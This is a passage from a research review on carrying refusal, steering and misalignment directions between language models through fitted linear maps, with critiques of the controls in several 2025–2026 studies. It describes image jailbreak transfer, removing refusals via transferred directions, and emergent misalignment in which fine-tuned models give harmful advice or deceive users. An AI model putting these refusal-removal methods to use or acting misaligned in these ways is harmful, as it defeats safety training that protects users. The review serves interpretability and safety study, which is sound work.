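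UltraBreak shows that mismatched projectors do not always prevent transfer. This is compatible with the geometric explanation, since limiting the search could steer it towards features that different projectors treat alike. But it counts against *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of Gupta and colleagues' paper, which suggests that such mismatches are a natural defence against transfer attacks. The later version also calls geometric alignment the deciding mechanism, but the evidence better fits the 2025 version, which called it one sufficient condition.

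### Shared components and closed models

None of the image jailbreaks from Schaeffer, Rando or Gupta was tested on a closed model, but a different kind of image attack does work on closed models. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that images altered using publicly available CLIP vision encoders reliably mislead closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, about what the images show. The closed models may contain encoders related to CLIP, or their own training may have led them to rely on similar visual features, but an outsider can't tell which.

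These attacks change how a model interprets an image without targeting its safety training. A misleading image only has to exploit how models recognise objects, which seems to be widely shared. A jailbreak image also has to make the language model comply with requests it should refuse, and Schaeffer's images failed to do that even when the source and target models had the same encoder. Knowing that a closed model shares a component with an open one is therefore most useful when the weakness is in that component.

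## Stitching: translating one model's internal states into another's

Vectors copied unchanged from one language model into another mostly failed, but a fitted map may be able to translate between the models' coordinates. Stitching means feeding translated hidden states into the second model to see whether that model still works. The same kind of map can translate a single probe or steering direction.

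### Fitting a map

Researchers run both models on the same texts and record pairs of hidden states, xᵢ from the source and yᵢ from the target. They then look for a matrix W and an offset b that minimise

Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ + b − yᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the translation error. The second keeps the weights in W small, with a strength λ that the researchers choose. This limit matters because a map from a Gemma 2 model of width 2,304 to one of width 3,584 has over 8 million weights. With few texts, it could match every training pair perfectly without generalizing to new texts. This method is called ridge regression.

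As a toy example, suppose three texts give the source the hidden states (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and give the target (5, 0), (5, 1) and (3, 0). With λ = 0, the best map is

W = [0 −2; 1 0], b = (5, 0)

and it fits all three pairs exactly. The test is a new text. If the source's state is (2, 1), the map predicts (3, 2), which the researchers compare with the target's actual state.

Researchers usually report the map's accuracy as R², which is 1 minus the total squared error divided by the total squared distance of the target's states from their average. A perfect map scores 1, one that always guesses the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

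To carry a steering direction, one multiplies it by W and leaves out b. As *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains, a direction is a difference between two states, so the offset cancels. In the example, (4, 0) becomes (0, 4). (Probes follow a separate rule, covered below.)

### Why a working stitch can mislead

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) traces the idea to Lenc and Vedaldi, who showed in 2015 that some early layers of one image classifier could feed into another trained on different pictures. Bansal and colleagues joined the first layers of one classifier to the later layers of another through a simple trainable layer. The error rose by at most 3 percentage points when the two classifiers differed only in their random starting weights. It rose by at most 5 points when one had learned from labelled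 images and the other without labels, even though the CKA similarity of such pairs ranged from 0.35 to 0.9.

Bansal and colleagues trained the connecting layer to produce correct final answers. This is a weakness because the layer can learn to send the second network whatever makes it answer correctly, even if this looks nothing like the states it normally receives. As a check, they used an untrained network for the first layers, and the error rose sharply. But *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) found that an untrained network's highest layers could reuse a trained network's features with only a 3% relative drop in accuracy, so a check on the first network can miss a problem with the second.

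Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found another warning sign when they connected every pair of layers in 16 small image classifiers. Late layers of one network worked well with much earlier layers of another, even though those earlier layers should need quite different information. They suspected that the connecting layer was producing inputs that got correct answers from the second network without translating the first network's states, though their numerical check was inconclusive.

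Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched clustered random noise into trained image classifiers, even though the noise carries no information about what a handwritten digit looks like. A plausible mechanism is that the connecting layer maps each cluster of noise to internal states that the classifier gives the matching label.

Fitting the map to the target's hidden states, as in the formula above, avoids this problem because the fit doesn't use the final answer. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that this can be too strict, since it also penalises differences that have no effect on the later layers. For safety findings, I think a test that is too strict is better than one that is too lenient.

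The texts used to fit the map matter too. If a map for carrying a refusal direction is fitted on harmful and harmless requests, the target's states already differ between the two groups, so the map could learn the target's refusal direction from any source model whose states also differ between them. A map fitted on general text is a harder test, because it can only carry the direction if the two models' wider geometry matches.

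### Stitching language models of different sizes

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, paired a smaller and a larger model from each of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. For each pair, they fitted maps in both directions at once, using 180,000 passages of general web text. They added a penalty if a state sent to the other model and back did not return to its starting point.

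They first started processing a text in one model and finished in the other, then measured the error in predicting the next token (lower is better). GPT-2 small scored 3.07 alone and GPT-2 medium 2.77. Starting in small and finishing in medium gave 3.08, about the same as small alone. Stitching worked less well for Gemma. The 2-billion-parameter model scored 2.52 alone and the 9-billion one 2.36, but starting in the small model and finishing in the large one gave 3.28. Sending the small model's states to the large model's space and back gave 2.53, so the map kept nearly everything the small model needs, but the large model apparently needs something the mapped states lack.

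Chen and colleagues also transferred whole dictionaries of features between models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called its dictionary. Ideally, each direction stands for one recognisable feature. In Gemma, the small model's dictionary left 21% of the variation in its own hidden states unexplained, and 42% in the large model's. The loss is partly unavoidable, because directions from a 2,304-dimensional space can fill only part of a 3,584-dimensional space. Still, in the Pythia pair, starting from a transferred dictionary reduced the computation needed to train a new one by 30% to 50%.

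Features for structure, such as the last comma in a list, carried over fairly consistently. Features for meaning, such as food or animals, tended to carry over either well or badly. A feature for harmful requests would presumably be in the second group.

Chen and colleagues translated the larger Pythia model's hidden states into the smaller model's space and applied the smaller model's probes there. On average across eight classification tasks, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model.

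### Some languages carried over and others did not

For steering, Chen and colleagues tried to make the Gemma models answer English prompts in another language. They computed a direction for each of 20 European languages by subtracting the average hidden state on English text from the average on its translation. They then compared a model's own direction with one carried from the other model. These are six of the languages, with the percentage of 163 answers that came out in the right one:

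| Language | 2B, own direction | 2B, carried from 9B | 9B, own direction | 9B, carried from 2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Chen and colleagues summarise each result as recovery, which is the effect of the carried direction divided by the effect of the target's own direction, capped at 1. The recoveries cluster near 0 and near 1, so an average over all the languages would describe few of them well.

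Recovery is a poor measure when the target model's own direction rarely works. In the 9B model, recovery counts as 1 for French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese because the carried directions did far better than the model's own, which worked at most 9% of the time. It also counts as 1 for Polish and Romanian, although neither direction worked more than about 1% of the time. The raw percentages still show the divide between languages. Directions carried from the 2B model to the 9B model worked 53% to 83% of the time for six languages, 31% for Swedish, 14% for Danish and at most 4% for the other twelve.

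Directions for common languages tended to carry over better. Chen and colleagues estimated how common each language was from the same web text they had used to fit the map, so the map may have been fitted on too little Greek or Czech to translate those directions well. Alternatively, the two models may represent rarer languages less similarly. The Greek result somewhat supports the first explanation, since each model has its own Greek direction that works at least 85% of the time. Refitting the map with more Greek text would be a simple way to test this.

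Directions for instruction-following, such as obeying formatting rules, carried over less well than those for common languages. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they computed these directions at the end of a chat prompt, where special tokens mark the turns of the conversation. Those tokens don't occur in ordinary web text, so the map wasn't trained on them. Refusal directions could also carry over less well for this reason, since Arditi and colleagues took them from the tokens between the instruction and the reply.

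### From small models to large ones

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a linear map plus an offset relates the hidden states of any two models with the same tokenizer and training data. Bello, Das and colleagues tested this on the same two sizes of Gemma 2, fitting the maps on 10 million tokens. For the chat versions, a third of the text came from chat conversations, which may have avoided the problem with special tokens.

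A refusal direction translated from either chat model to the other removed refusals about as well as the target model's own direction. That is encouraging, but the result is based on only 15 scored answers at each steering strength.

They also carried directions for 13 traits, such as narcissism and openness, from the small base model to the large one, and tested them on multiple-choice questions. For each question, they measured how strongly the large model preferred one answer when steered with the carried direction and when steered with its own. The two sets of preferences had an average correlation of 0.73 to 0.98, depending on the trait.

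These correlations probably overstate the match. A model's answers depend heavily on the question, so two unrelated directions could give highly correlated preferences if the steering was weak, and with no steering the correlation would be exactly 1. Steering with an unrelated direction as a control would show how much of the correlation comes from the questions alone. The paper's formula also adds the map's offset to the carried direction, which mixes in a constant unrelated to the trait.

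*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) fitted a map between two models from the same family without running any text through them. A language model stores an output vector for every token in its vocabulary and compares the final hidden state with these vectors to choose the next token. Lee and colleagues fitted the map from one model's output vectors for 100,000 tokens to the other model's vectors for the same tokens.

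This map also worked on steering directions from the middle layers. Because layers add to the hidden state instead of replacing it, a push towards certain words in an earlier layer can persist to the end. Across seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, directions from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters mostly had effects on the 8-billion-parameter model similar to those of its own directions. However, the example given for refusal is a multiple-choice question where the model can decline to give an opinion on whether God exists, which is quite different from refusing to help with a crime.

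Bello and colleagues asked whether such transfers would still work across much larger gaps in size. *VERS* (2026) found that at least one does in the Qwen3 family, from a 1.7-billion-parameter model to models of up to 235 billion. The transferred direction makes a reasoning model express less doubt and write less. It worked at every size tested, with the steering strength tuned separately for each model. A tool that describes hidden states in words transferred only partly. States reconstructed after a round trip through the tool kept 63% of the variation in the small model but only 33% to 39% in the larger ones, and the descriptions contained little that was specific to the larger model.

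### When a rotation is enough

All these transfers stay within a model family. Murphy and Brostow's experiment with word directions crossed families, and a rotation did nearly as well as the best linear map. Most of what the rotation missed seems to be differences in scale. In late layers, the rotation alone gave a correlation of 0.72 with the side effects of the target's own directions. Adding a rescaling based on how much each model's own vectors vary raised the correlation to 0.77, compared with 0.78 for the best linear map.

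Murphy and Brostow offer a partial explanation. The models they studied rescale each hidden state to a standard length before passing it to a layer. The layer's weights could undo a rotation of the space, but they could not undo the effect that stretching one axis would have on the rescaling. A model's behaviour therefore fixes the angles between its directions. This does not explain why two separately trained models should have similar angles, but Murphy and Brostow conjecture that both have learned the same relations between concepts.

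They also rotated word directions from language models, most of them trained only on text, into a vision–language model. When they added a direction to one half of a composite image, the model reported the new object only in that half in 92% of tests. Directions rotated between language models and image classifiers that had never seen text had a much weaker effect, 20% to 23% as strong as that of the target model's own direction.

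### Maps that failed in another domain

In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, a separate paper from their work on refusal directions, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) tested 20 pairings of a larger "teacher" model with a smaller "student", mostly from different families. They fitted maps between the models' internal states on either questions about common misconceptions or school arithmetic problems. On new questions of the same kind, R² averaged 0.34 for misconceptions and 0.26 for arithmetic. Shuffled pairs gave −0.27 and −0.22, respectively.

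The maps failed in all 20 pairings when Armstrong and colleagues tested them on the other kind of question. R² averaged −3.83 for maps fitted on misconceptions and tested on arithmetic, and −1.73 for the reverse. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of reasoning occupy orthogonal parts of the models' spaces.

The failure is clear, but R² can't support that conclusion. Suppose the target's states on arithmetic problems typically lie 1 unit from their average, and a map places every one of them 2 units off in the same direction. R² is then 1 − 2²/1² = −3, yet the map would translate every steering direction perfectly, because the constant error cancels when one state is subtracted from another. Something like this may have happened here, since the shuffled maps scored much better than the maps from the other domain. The shuffled maps contained no information about individual questions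 but could still learn the right average for their domain. Another possibility is that the 200 questions used to fit each map covered too little of the space, which later work on refusal directions examines.

A constant error could also help reconcile two results about rotations. Armstrong and colleagues found that maps limited to a rotation scored even lower than shuffled ones, at −0.56 and −1.29. Their rotation had no offset or scaling, and they scored it on whole hidden states. Murphy and Brostow subtracted the averages first and tested only the effects of the directions they transferred.

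Armstrong and colleagues also used their maps to correct mistakes. When the teacher answered a question correctly and the student did not, they blended the teacher's translated state into the student's. With the best of 128 combinations of layers and strengths for each pairing, this corrected about a quarter of the student's errors on average, in both domains. Selecting the best combination probably inflates these rates, and the shuffled control tested only how well the maps fit.

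How well a map fitted was almost uncorrelated with how many errors it corrected (r ≈ −0.07). This makes sense because each map was fitted to reproduce the student's own states, so a perfect map would restore the state that had led to the wrong answer and correct nothing. Given this weak correlation, a poor fit (low R²) in another domain doesn't settle whether steering there would fail.

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) transferred emotion directions between models whose own emotion directions were almost unrelated when compared number by number. A map fitted on 3,000 generic images, none from an emotion dataset, was enough for the transferred directions to steer the receiving model. So a map fitted on general data can sometimes transfer a specific concept, although emotions in faces may be easier to transfer than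 refusal.

### What a map needs from the target

To fit the map, researchers need the target's hidden states at a chosen layer for the same inputs they gave the source. If the two models split text into tokens differently, researchers also need token positions where the states correspond. Armstrong and colleagues used the last token of each question, and Murphy and Brostow used words that are a single token in every model. Lee and colleagues' method can be fitted without hidden states, but it needs the target's output vectors, which are part of its weights. Steering the target with the result requires changing its hidden states while it runs.

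A closed model's interface provides none of this. The model computes token probabilities, where available, by comparing its final hidden state with output vectors that an outsider cannot see. These probabilities do not reveal the states in the middle layers, where most of these maps operate. Collecting more answers would not show which map is needed, because rotated versions of the target would each need a different map but give the same output.

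## A refusal direction carried between 110 pairs of models

The stitching experiments with refusal stayed within one model family and scored few answers. Armstrong and colleagues tested refusal directions on a much larger scale, carrying them between all 110 ordered pairs of 11 open-weight chat models. The models came from five families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral) and had 1 to 72 billion parameters. Success depended far more on the texts they used to fit the map between two models than on which two models they paired.

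### How to measure recovery

For each model, the researchers computed a refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, usually at a layer halfway through the model. They used a linear map to convert the direction for each target model, then added the result to the target's hidden states while it answered 64 new harmless prompts. They measured how well the direction carried over by how often the target refused. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

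As in Chen and colleagues' experiments, recovery is the effect of the carried direction as a share of the effect of the target's own, but here without a cap at 1:

R = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_own − E₀)

Here E is the refusal rate with each direction and E₀ is the rate without steering. At one steering strength, the targets refused 2% of harmless prompts without steering, 66% with their own directions and 45% with directions carried through a map for ordinary questions. From these averages, recovery is (45 − 2) / (66 − 2), or 67%.

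For each target, the study's main figures use the smallest of five strengths at which the target's own direction made it refuse at least half of the harmless prompts. This is a demanding test because a carried direction that points slightly the wrong way pushes less towards refusal, and at the smallest strength that works, the reduced push may be too weak. Recovery with the ordinary-question map was 54% at the chosen strengths and 67% over the full range.

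Armstrong and colleagues used Mistral 7B only as a source because it refused just 9% of harmful prompts to begin with, and recovery is hard to interpret when the target's own direction has little effect. The refusal results therefore cover 100 pairs, while two other tests cover all 110.

The controls were three directions of the same size as the carried refusal direction: a random direction, a random direction at right angles to the target model's refusal direction, and a random direction in the source model, carried through the ordinary-question map.

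### The texts behind the map

The ordinary-question map used 5,400 questions from nine domains, including law, programming and school mathematics. Other maps added harmful and harmless requests, without telling the map which were which. The table gives average recovery for adding refusal to harmless prompts and for removing it from harmful ones:

| Texts used to fit the map | Adding refusal | Removing refusal |
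| --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics only | 2% | 4% |
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 71% |
| Ordinary questions and requests from other datasets | 88% | 78% |
| Ordinary questions, 256 harmful and 256 harmless requests | 102% | 82% |
| The 512 requests alone | 101% | 79% |

The controls recovered at most 1% when adding refusal, and the mathematics map recovered barely more. A shortage of texts does not explain the mathematics map's result, because it used 600 questions, while a map using only the 512 requests recovered 101%.

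Adding far fewer requests to the ordinary questions, 16 harmful and 16 harmless, still gave an average recovery of 102%. Recovery reached at least 80% in 97% of the 500 runs, and the lowest was 44%. Figures slightly above 100% mean little here, since recovery over the full range of strengths was 95% with all 512 requests in the map.

In one example, Llama 3.1 70B still named three programming jobs when steered with a refusal direction from Qwen2.5 7B, using a map built only from ordinary questions. When the map also included the requests, Llama declined to help, as it did when steered with its own direction.

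### What the 102% shows

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the refusal mechanism corresponds across models. The 102% figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it comes from maps fitted on harmful and harmless requests, and the algebra shows how such a map can reconstruct the target model's own refusal direction.

Let d be the source's refusal direction. For each text i used to fit the map, let xᵢ be the source's hidden state and yᵢ the target's, after subtracting each model's average, and let X be the table whose rows are the xᵢ. Working out the ridge regression gives the carried direction as

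Wd = Σᵢ aᵢyᵢ, where aᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹d

So the carried direction is a weighted sum of the target's own hidden states, and the source determines only the weights aᵢ. A text's weight is positive if the source represents it as more like a harmful request than a harmless one, and negative if the reverse is true.

Suppose the map uses only 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests, and the weights are +1/16 for each harmful request and −1/16 for each harmless one. The sum is then the target's average state on the harmful requests minus its average on the harmless ones, which is the target's own refusal direction. Any source that separates the two groups equally cleanly would give the same result.

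Real weights are less tidy, but the study's comparisons suggest that something like this happened. A refusal direction built directly in the target from the same 32 requests recovered 97%. The direction along which the target's states on those requests varied most recovered 92%, even though the labels were used only to decide which way it should point. The requests therefore already contained nearly everything needed to find the target's direction.

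The 102% recovery therefore shows that the models all separate harmful requests from harmless ones in a simple way. It is much weaker evidence that the rest of their internal geometry matches. Armstrong and colleagues sent random source directions only through the ordinary-question map. A useful further control would be to fit a map that pairs the source's state for each harmful request with the target's state for a *different* harmful request, and to do the same for harmless ones. If recovery stayed near 100%, the transfer would depend only on whether each request was harmful or harmless.

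The 54% result is better evidence of shared representations because the ordinary questions were not a set of harmful and harmless requests. Applying the same map to random directions from the source model recovered nothing, so the effect was specific to refusal.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found a similar range for truthfulness and sentiment. It used 12,800 neutral texts to fit maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Directions carried through these maps had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own directions when both were applied at strengths that disturbed the target's predictions on unrelated text equally. Some of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text.

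### Correct answers and sentiment

Armstrong and colleagues also carried over a direction that picks the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, and a probe that separates positive from negative film reviews. With the ordinary-question map, the correctness direction recovered 16% of the improvement on ARC, a set of science questions, and 77% on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Adding unlabelled answer options from the same datasets raised these figures to 88% and 98%. The sentiment probe was 81.7% accurate with the ordinary-question map and 89.6% accurate after they added reviews, about the same as the target's own probe.

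These two tools benefit more from transfer than refusal does, because their concepts are harder to find in the target's unlabelled states. On ARC, the direction along which the answer options varied most did worse than using no direction. The carried direction helped about as much as 25 labelled questions in the target. For refusal, the only labelling needed is choosing harmful and harmless requests, so carrying the direction saves no work.

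### The coverage score

Armstrong and colleagues explain the effect of the texts with a score they call coverage, which measures how much of the source model's refusal direction lies along axes on which the map's texts vary.

For example, suppose the source's refusal direction is (3, 4), and the texts vary a lot in the first number but never in the second. The map can learn from them what the first number corresponds to in the target, but not what the second does, so it carries (3, 4) as if it were (3, 0). The original direction has length 5 and the remaining part has length 3, so coverage is 3/5, or 0.6.

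In general, the score is

c = ‖(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀXd‖ / ‖d‖

Along each main axis of variation in the source model's states, the map keeps a share s/(s + λ) of the direction, where s is the sum of the texts' squared distances from their average along that axis. This share runs from 0 to 1. If λ is 1, the map keeps 99% of the direction along an axis where s is 99, half where s is 1 and none where s is 0.

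The paper then proves a limit on how far the carried direction can go wrong. It assumes that the target's states are a linear function of the source's plus random noise, y = Ax + b + ε. Averaged over the noise, the carried direction minus the target's own is

−λA(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹d

and the angle θ between the two satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), where κ = ‖A‖ · ‖d‖ / ‖Ad‖

The factor κ is 1 if A stretches no direction more than the refusal direction, and larger otherwise. In the example above with κ = 1, the limit is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, or about 53 degrees, which equals the angle between (3, 4) and (3, 0).

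For refusal, average coverage was 0.46 with the mathematics map, 0.88 with ordinary questions and 0.995 with all 512 requests added. If κ is 1, the error is at most about 28 degrees with ordinary questions and 6 degrees with all the requests added. But κ depends on the pair of models, and at a coverage of 0.88 there is no limit on the error once κ exceeds about 2.1. The proposition therefore better explains why near-complete coverage should work than why ordinary questions recovered about half.

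Recovery rose sharply with coverage, from an average of 4% of the refusal effect in runs with coverage below 0.8 to 99% in runs with coverage of at least 0.95. Across all 3,500 refusal runs, the rank correlation between coverage and recovery was 0.67.

The 3,500 runs behind that correlation vary less than their number suggests, because they come from only seven maps, with 500 runs each. Five of the seven maps included harmful and harmless requests in their data. Presumably most runs above 0.95 used those five maps, and most runs below 0.8 used the mathematics map. The switch may therefore largely reflect whether the map's data included such requests. This could be tested by raising coverage with much more ordinary text and no harmful requests, then checking whether recovery rises as much.

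The data used to fit the map must cover the kind of hidden states a direction is applied to, and similar subject matter isn't enough. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, yet the correctness direction recovered only 16% on ARC. That direction is applied to states recorded after a question *and* a possible answer, but the map was fitted only on questions.

The same idea helps explain why maps failed between misconceptions and arithmetic in the earlier study by Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee. In the new study, a map fitted on one of the nine domains had an average R² of 0.48 on new prompts from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. A single map fitted on all nine scored 0.47. The failures came from applying a map beyond the texts it was fitted on, so they don't show that no common map exists. Adding variety helped, but a map fitted on eight domains still scored −0.62 on the ninth.

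### Did similarity predict recovery?

These models were very similar by the usual scores. In a slightly larger group of 17 chat models, CKA averaged 0.84 halfway through the layers, compared with 0.01 when the researchers shuffled the prompts. On average, a pair of models shared 37% of each prompt's ten nearest neighbours.

High similarity was not enough for a direction to carry over. The same pairs recovered 2%, 54% or 102% on average depending on the map, even though a pair's CKA on a given set of prompts is the same whichever map is used.

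Similarity could still have predicted which pairs did better with the same map, but Armstrong and colleagues don't report how CKA relates to recovery across pairs. They do report that maps fit better between models whose distances between prompts were more alike (rank correlation 0.62 at mid depth). However, a better-fitting map doesn't necessarily steer better, as the earlier study found when it used maps to correct mistakes.

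Only the ordinary-question map is much use for testing whether similarity between models predicts recovery, because nearly every pair recovered about 100% once the requests were in the map. With ordinary questions, recovery averaged 58% within families and 53% between them, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty. The difference in size between the two models also had little relation to recovery (a rank correlation of −0.17). With the requests added, Llama 3.2 1B steered Llama 3.1 70B at 101% recovery, and the larger model steered the smaller at 96%.

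Armstrong and colleagues contrast this with work by Agarwal, who found that steering across architectures gets worse below about 1.7 billion parameters. Agarwal's test may have been too weak to support a firm conclusion. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that the test covered all 20 ordered pairs of five models and measured how often steering had an effect. The rate was 71.0% for directions carried over from another model, 68.0% for the target model's own directions and 65.7% for the baseline. The advantage of carried directions was not statistically significant.

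Recovery depended more on the target model than on family or size. With the ordinary-question map, average recovery by target ranged from 12% for Qwen2.5 7B to 81% for Gemma 2 2B. Coverage did not predict which pairs had high recovery here (rank correlation −0.05).

A more direct test of the pair worked somewhat better. Armstrong and colleagues replaced the target's hidden state on ordinary prompts with the mapped state from the source, then measured how much the target's next-token predictions changed. Pairs with smaller changes tended to have higher recovery, but the correlation was only −0.35, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to 0.05. It was −0.46 when they compared different sources for the same target. Choosing the source that changed the predictions least raised average recovery from 54% to 67%, while the best source in hindsight would have given 80%.

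A high CKA score is a poor predictor of whether a refusal direction will carry over through a particular map. The study included few dissimilar models, with CKA averaging 0.87 within families and 0.82 between them, so it doesn't show whether low similarity would prevent transfer.

### Other attempts to carry refusal

Several other studies carried refusal directions between models, and most also used some information about refusal in the target to fit their maps. Oozeer and colleagues did so in 2025 with models of up to 3 billion parameters. According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer's team mainly used a nonlinear map, fitted it on the same data that defined the steering directions, and had mixed or negative results with linear maps. The results of Armstrong and colleagues suggest that linearity need not be the obstacle, since their nonlinear map, fitted on ordinary questions, recovered 54%,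 the same as their linear one.

*Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (Cristofano, 2026) transfers a refusal direction between models using a list of 20 concepts instead of a map between hidden states. The method describes the source model's refusal direction as a mixture of that model's directions for these concepts, then builds the same mixture from the target model's directions for the same concepts. Across eight pairs of models, refusal rates on harmful prompts fell from 92–99% to 0–14%. In one pair, the rate fell by 81 percentage points with the transferred direction and by 2 with a random direction, and it rose slightly with a mixture for mathematics.

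Cristofano says the method uses no harmful prompts or refusal labels from the target. But one of the 20 concepts contrasts harmful requests with harmless fact-checking, another contrasts complying with refusing, and a third includes stock refusals. The target's directions for these concepts could contain most of its refusal direction. Repeating the test without these three concepts would show how much of the effect depends on a shared mixture of more general ones.

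Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, carried refusal directions between very different architectures. Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model, which passes information along a text through a running internal state, while Llama and Mistral use attention to access earlier tokens. When they removed refusal from Falcon-Mamba using a direction carried from Llama by a rotation, the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer rose from 10.5% to 44.0%. The share was 41.5% with Falcon-Mamba's own direction and 9.0% with a random one.

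Bosco and Srinivasan used linear maps to test three pairs of models, both ways. Their figures imply recovery of between 61% and 159%, with the highest value from Falcon-Mamba to Llama. Recovery can exceed 100% because a target's own refusal direction isn't always the most effective one. The results were less clear for RWKV-6, a recurrent model, where the carried direction raised unsafe answers from 3.0% to 54.7% but a random direction also raised them to 32.3%.

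Success with a rotation does not prove that the models share a representation. Bosco and Srinivasan argue that it does, because a rotation cannot create the target's refusal direction. But a rotation can turn any single direction into any other, and one fitted on harmful and harmless prompts, as theirs was, will tend to line up the difference between the two groups in one model with the same difference in the other. Their random control does not rule this out. They sent a random direction through the map, but then removed any part of the result that lay along the target's refusal direction. That part would have shown whether the map pushes everything towards refusal.

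A fairer comparison with the 54% comes from Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, who fitted their maps only on harmless prompts. They studied a related behaviour, whether a model proposes harmful actions when it has access to tools, such as filtering out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods. They carried a direction for this behaviour from a smaller model to a larger one in each of three families. The table gives the change in the rate of harmful proposals, in percentage points, after adding each direction:

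| Larger model | Carried direction | Its own direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 27B | +76.0 | +0.9 |
| Ministral 3 14B | +3.6 | +7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +27.5 | +76.8 |

Reversing the carried direction reduced harmful proposals by 7.7 points in Ministral and 35.2 in Llama. A map trained without harmful requests can therefore carry a safety-related direction, but the size of the effect is unpredictable. Recovery would be meaningless for Qwen because its own direction had almost no effect. The two directions for Llama also differed in strength because Bonás and colleagues chose each strength separately.

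One control raises a further doubt about the Llama result. A direction computed after shuffling the labels raised the rate by 46.5 points in Llama, more than the carried direction did, whereas random directions changed it by less than 2 points in each of the larger models. Shuffling removes the link between hidden states and harmful behaviour, but the resulting direction is still a combination of states from the same kind of prompts. At the strength used, pushing Llama along some of those states may have been enough to change its behaviour. A random direction would not test for this, so it is too weak a control.

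### A direction copied without a map

The clearest failure came from applying a refusal direction to a second model without a map. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) found the direction in LLaDA 8B, a diffusion model that writes by filling in masked words over several passes instead of from left to right. Removing it lowered LLaDA's refusal of harmful prompts from 97% to 0%, and the direction worked almost as well on Chinese prompts. Applied unchanged to Llama 3 8B, it had no measurable effect on refusal.

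Shnaidman and colleagues conclude that representations of safety depend on the architecture. Their test can't show this, because a copied direction would usually fail even between two copies of the same model whose representations differ only by a rotation. Bosco and Srinivasan achieved transfer between comparably different architectures by first fitting a map between the models' representations, so the obvious next step is to fit one between LLaDA and Llama.

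### Access to the target

Every successful transfer here required access to the target model's internals. Bonás and colleagues also needed the target's answers to choose the steering strength. Cristofano suggests that researchers might one day use token probabilities to approximate the concept comparisons for closed models, but did not test this idea.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that, for now, anyone with enough access to a model to transfer a refusal direction into it can also find that model's refusal direction directly.

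## A misalignment direction that did no better than a random one

In the refusal experiments by Armstrong and colleagues, random directions had almost no effect, so the effects of directions carried over from another model count as evidence that the models share something. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, ran a similar test on emergent misalignment. Six carried directions changed how the target models behaved, but random directions of the same length had comparable effects in all six cases.

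The behaviour was emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can start to misbehave on unrelated requests too, for example by giving harmful advice or deceiving the user.

### Code in unrelated answers

Syed fine-tuned four small chat models (Qwen2.5 1.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Ministral 3 3B) on the same set of about 6,000 examples of insecure code. A program then counted how many of their answers to 115 prompts contained code or referred to insecure coding, which Syed calls code spillover. Only 15 of the prompts were about coding. Each model gave 4 such answers before fine-tuning. Afterwards, Qwen gave 76, Llama 72, Ministral 50 and Gemma 43.

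The program's labels matched human labels on all 60 answers used to check it, but code spillover is a narrow proxy for misalignment. It excludes advice to lie to a friend if the answer contains no code, and includes correct answers to harmless questions if they come with an unnecessary script. Llama's spillover was almost as common on neutral reasoning questions (12 of 15) as on questions about power-seeking (13 of 15), so the measure may partly reflect a tendency to write code.

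Syed computed each model's misalignment direction v by subtracting the original version's average hidden state at the end of the prompt from the fine-tuned version's average on the same prompts. Syed then subtracted αv from the fine-tuned model's hidden state, with α set to 0.25, 0.5 and 1. At α = 1, this cancels the average change that fine-tuning made at that point.

With the best α, the number of answers with code fell by 51 in Llama, 38 in Qwen, 38 in Ministral and 21 in Gemma. Random and orthogonal directions of the same length changed at most 2 answers in Llama, Qwen and Ministral. Gemma was borderline because one of the four random directions had at least half the effect of the real one.

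Syed also fine-tuned Qwen on secure code as a control and found no difference along the resulting direction (an effect size of 0.0). This is odd because two averages always differ along the line that joins them, unless they are the same. The result therefore means that this training hardly changed Qwen's hidden states. The control would be more convincing if the training had clearly changed the model in some other way.

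### Six effects and their controls

Syed next fitted a linear map between every ordered pair of models, 12 in all, and used it to carry each direction into the other models. In six pairs, subtracting the carried direction removed at most one answer with code. The other six looked much more successful:

| Source → target | Answers with code before | After | Reduction | Reduction with the target's own direction |
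| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
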